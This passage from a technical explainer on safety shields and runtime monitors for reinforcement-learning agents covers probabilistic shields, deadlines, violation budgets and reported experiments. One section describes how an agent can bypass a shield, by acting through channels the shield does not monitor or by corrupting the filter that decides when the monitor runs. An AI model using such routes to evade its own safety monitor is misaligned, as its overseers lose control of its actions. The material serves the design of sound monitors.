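Tracking a set of beliefs gave the best balance, but about a quarter of the runs still failed. The experiment counts stuck runs separately from failures, but a real aircraft that got stuck would still have to act, so its designer would need to provide a fallback. Perception errors mattered much less when each report almost identified the true state. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, every shield tested could keep 97 to 99 percent of runs safe.

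### When actions bypass the shield

Anderson's requirements that a reference monitor be tamper-proof and always invoked also apply to shields. For example, if the agent can change the target speed of a cruise control that the shield does not monitor, it can speed up at gap 1 without proposing to accelerate.

Schneider pointed out that if a monitor saves time by filtering out actions that would not change its automaton's state, a target can evade the monitor by corrupting the filter, without touching the automaton. A shield that runs only when another car is near has the same weakness, so the code that switches it on needs as much protection as the shield itself.

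The shield must also stay on after training. When the shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm can penalise the proposed action or credit it with the reward the replacement earned. If the proposed action gets the reward, training doesn't discourage the agent from proposing it again. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that even with penalties, nothing guarantees that the trained agent avoids unsafe actions.

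Some designs deliberately let the agent bypass the shield. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) build a shield while the agent is still collecting data about its environment. At first the shield treats unfamiliar actions as risky, which prevents the agent from collecting the data that might show they are safe. At each training step, the agent therefore has a 5 percent chance of taking a random action without consulting the shield, and the shield's guarantee does not cover these actions. When Brorholt and colleagues removed this exception, the agent missed better routes in two of their five test environments.

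### Goals and deadlines

Even when all the conditions hold, the car's shield allows the agent to brake at every step, so the car can stay safely parked forever. "The car eventually arrives" is a liveness property, so there is no particular step at which the shield must force the car to move. The shield also cannot buffer the agent's commands, because the car needs one at every step.

*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes shields that ensure, with probability one, that an agent with incomplete information eventually reaches its goal. There is no upper limit on the number of steps this takes, just as no fixed number of fair coin tosses is sure to produce heads. The agent may still violate the specification if the model is wrong about which transitions are possible.

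A deadline turns the goal into a safety property, which a shield can enforce if the controller can meet the deadline. Suppose the owner requires the car to accelerate at least once in every four steps. Under the original model, this requirement conflicts with the rule against crashing, because an agent at gap 1 has to brake forever if the car ahead subtracts 1 from the gap at every step.

The two rules become compatible if the car ahead never subtracts 1 twice in a row. Starting at gap 3, the agent can accelerate once, brake three times and repeat. Over these four steps, its actions add 2 to the gap and the car ahead subtracts at most 2, so the gap is at least 3 when the agent next accelerates. The gap never falls below 1. A shield can therefore enforce both rules by making the agent brake early enough and then accelerate when the deadline arrives.

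A three-step deadline would be too short. In six steps, the agent would have to accelerate at least twice and could brake at most four times, so its moves would add at most 2 to the gap, while the car ahead could subtract 3. If this pattern repeated, the gap would shrink until the agent had to break one of the rules.

### Limits on how often runs fail

In some environments, no action is completely safe. If the car ahead might occasionally subtract 2, the owner may have to accept a small probability of a crash. A rule such as "at most one run in a million may crash" is a condition on the set of runs, so no one can tell from a single run whether the system complies.

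*Probabilistic shields* address such cases with a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute a risk for each action, which is the probability of a violation if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows an action *a* when

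> δ × risk(*a*) ≤ risk(safest action).

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. If the agent stops making progress, the shield can temporarily lower δ.

This shield guarantees that the safest action is always available, but it does not limit the share of runs that fail. Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a series of bad choices could still violate the rule with high probability. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three stages. In each of the first two, the agent can take either a safe action or one with a 10 percent chance of failure. The third stage has a 10 percent chance of failure whatever the agent does.

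Suppose the limit on the total failure probability is 20 percent. Taking one risky action gives 19 percent, but taking both gives 27.1 percent. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows both, because each one raises the risk from the lowest achievable 10 percent to 19 percent, which is less than double. To enforce the limit, the shield would have to record whether the agent had already taken a risk.

Another of their examples shows that memory does not solve the whole problem. A coin toss sends the agent left or right. On either side, the agent can choose a safe action or one that certainly fails, and the owner accepts failure in up to half of all runs. An agent that chooses the failing action on only one side complies, but one that chooses it on both sides always fails. To stop the second agent, the shield has to block the failing action on at least one side, but it then interferes with a compliant agent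 that chooses it only there. Heck and colleagues proved that this can happen for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, so no general method can produce shields that are both sound and fully transparent for such limits.

They therefore studied several compromises. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the side it did not visit. It never interferes with a compliant agent, but it does not stop the agent that always fails. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about the other side, so it is sound but blocks the failing action on both sides. A third kind divides the permitted risk in advance, for example by allowing the failing action only on the left. It is sound and could not allow any more without exceeding the limit.

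The shield must not change this division during a run. Suppose it begins every run by allowing no risk, then allows a risky action whenever the total risk would stay within the limit. If the coin sends the agent left, the shield has allowed no risk on the right, so it permits the failing action. It likewise permits the failing action when the coin sends the agent right, so the agent always fails. Updating the shield only between runs avoids this.

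Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead have the agent declare in advance where it will take risks. Their shield keeps a *violation budget*, the probability of failure that the run is still allowed. At each step, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the expected budget must not exceed the current one. In the coin example, to fail only on the left, the agent assigns 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which averages to the permitted 0.5. They proved that this shield is sound and, under mild assumptions, lets the agent obtain almost all the reward available to compliant agents. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields that receive only the agent's choices of action.

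### What happened in experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields without probabilities on robots in a grid, a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and their water tank. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's performance. These experiments were not a hard test of the guarantee's conditions, because the grid models were exact and the *Seaquest* shield read the game's internal state while the agent had to learn from the screen.

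Jansen and colleagues tested probabilistic shields on *Pac-Man*, using a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned from observation. Over 300 training games on a small board with one ghost, the shield raised the share of wins from 4 to 84 percent and the average score from −360 to 535. With three ghosts on a larger board, wins rose only from 1 to 7 percent, because the shield's ten-step lookahead was too short to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

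Brorholt and colleagues tested their adaptive shields in five environments, with 100 repetitions of each set-up. They assumed the shield's builder knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. In the "crossroads" environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road on which it may slip into danger. In "gravity", the agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. The results below are for fully trained agents.

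| Environment | Shield | Runs that fail | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | None | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| Crossroads | Learned model | 0.0% | 5.12 |
| Gravity | None | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| Gravity | Learned model | 3.9% | 8.27 |
| Gravity | True probabilities | 4.5% | 19.86 |

The unshielded agents had received penalties for violations during training, but the frequent rewards outweighed them. In "gravity", the last two rows suggest that only about half of the lost reward had to be given up for safety. The rest came from the shield's incomplete information, since a shield with the true probabilities allowed more than twice the reward at nearly the same failure rate.

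The learned shields did not always keep risk within the intended limit. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, 8.3 percent of runs failed, although the shield was meant to keep the risk below 5 percent. The shield often found no action that met the limit and fell back on the actions that seemed safest. Those tended to lie on a route the agent had already explored, even if an unexplored one might have been safer. The results also depended on how far ahead the shield looked. In "crossroads", looking 75 or fewer steps ahead left the failure rate at 40.1 percent, the same as with no shield.

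Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared two ways of building shields from sampled data in three environments, including a version of *Pac-Man*. Some shields used the single most likely value of each probability, while others guarded against every value in a confidence range. The researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. The single-value shields often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate. The more cautious shields met that level whenever they could be built. Their rewards were lower with few samples and approached those of a shield with the true model as the number grew. In some cases, the data were too sparse to build a cautious shield.

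This method also relies on a simulator that can sample any state and action. Brorholt and colleagues object that collecting the data in the real world could be dangerous, so they train the agent and build the shield together.

### Whether the guarantee is worth its cost

Alshiekh and colleagues argue that building a model is worth the effort because their shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. Brorholt and colleagues found that safety can reduce reward when risky behaviour would increase it, but they consider this a desirable trade-off in many applications. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say that methods which only penalise violations often work well but cannot provably guarantee safety at any given time.

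Strict guarantees can prevent an agent from doing its job. Jansen and colleagues introduced probabilistic shields partly because a total ban on violations restricts what the agent can learn and may be impossible to satisfy. Scarbro and Mangal found an extreme example in a grid world where the agent could run out of fuel. With a simple shield that used only the latest report, the agent completed about 97 percent of runs safely. With a more cautious shield that tracked many beliefs, it had no failures at the strictest setting, but every run got stuck. They concluded that tracking sets of beliefs is not a universal replacement for simpler methods.

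Whether a shield is worth using depends mainly on how bad a failure is. In "crossroads", the shield gave up 4.45 units of reward and prevented about 0.4 failures per run, so it is worth using if a failure is worse than losing about 11 units. In "gravity", that threshold was about 23 units with the learned model and 11 with the true probabilities, so a better model would have halved the reward lost for each failure prevented. Even the smaller loss may be too much for a warehouse robot that sometimes knocks over an empty box, but few people would object to it for an aircraft.

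This comparison uses failure rates measured for particular agents, and those rates may change whenever an agent learns something new. A sound shield's guarantee does not depend on what the agent has learned, so it is most valuable for agents that keep learning after deployment. The owner must keep checking the model and the sensors, but does not have to measure the failure rate again after every update.
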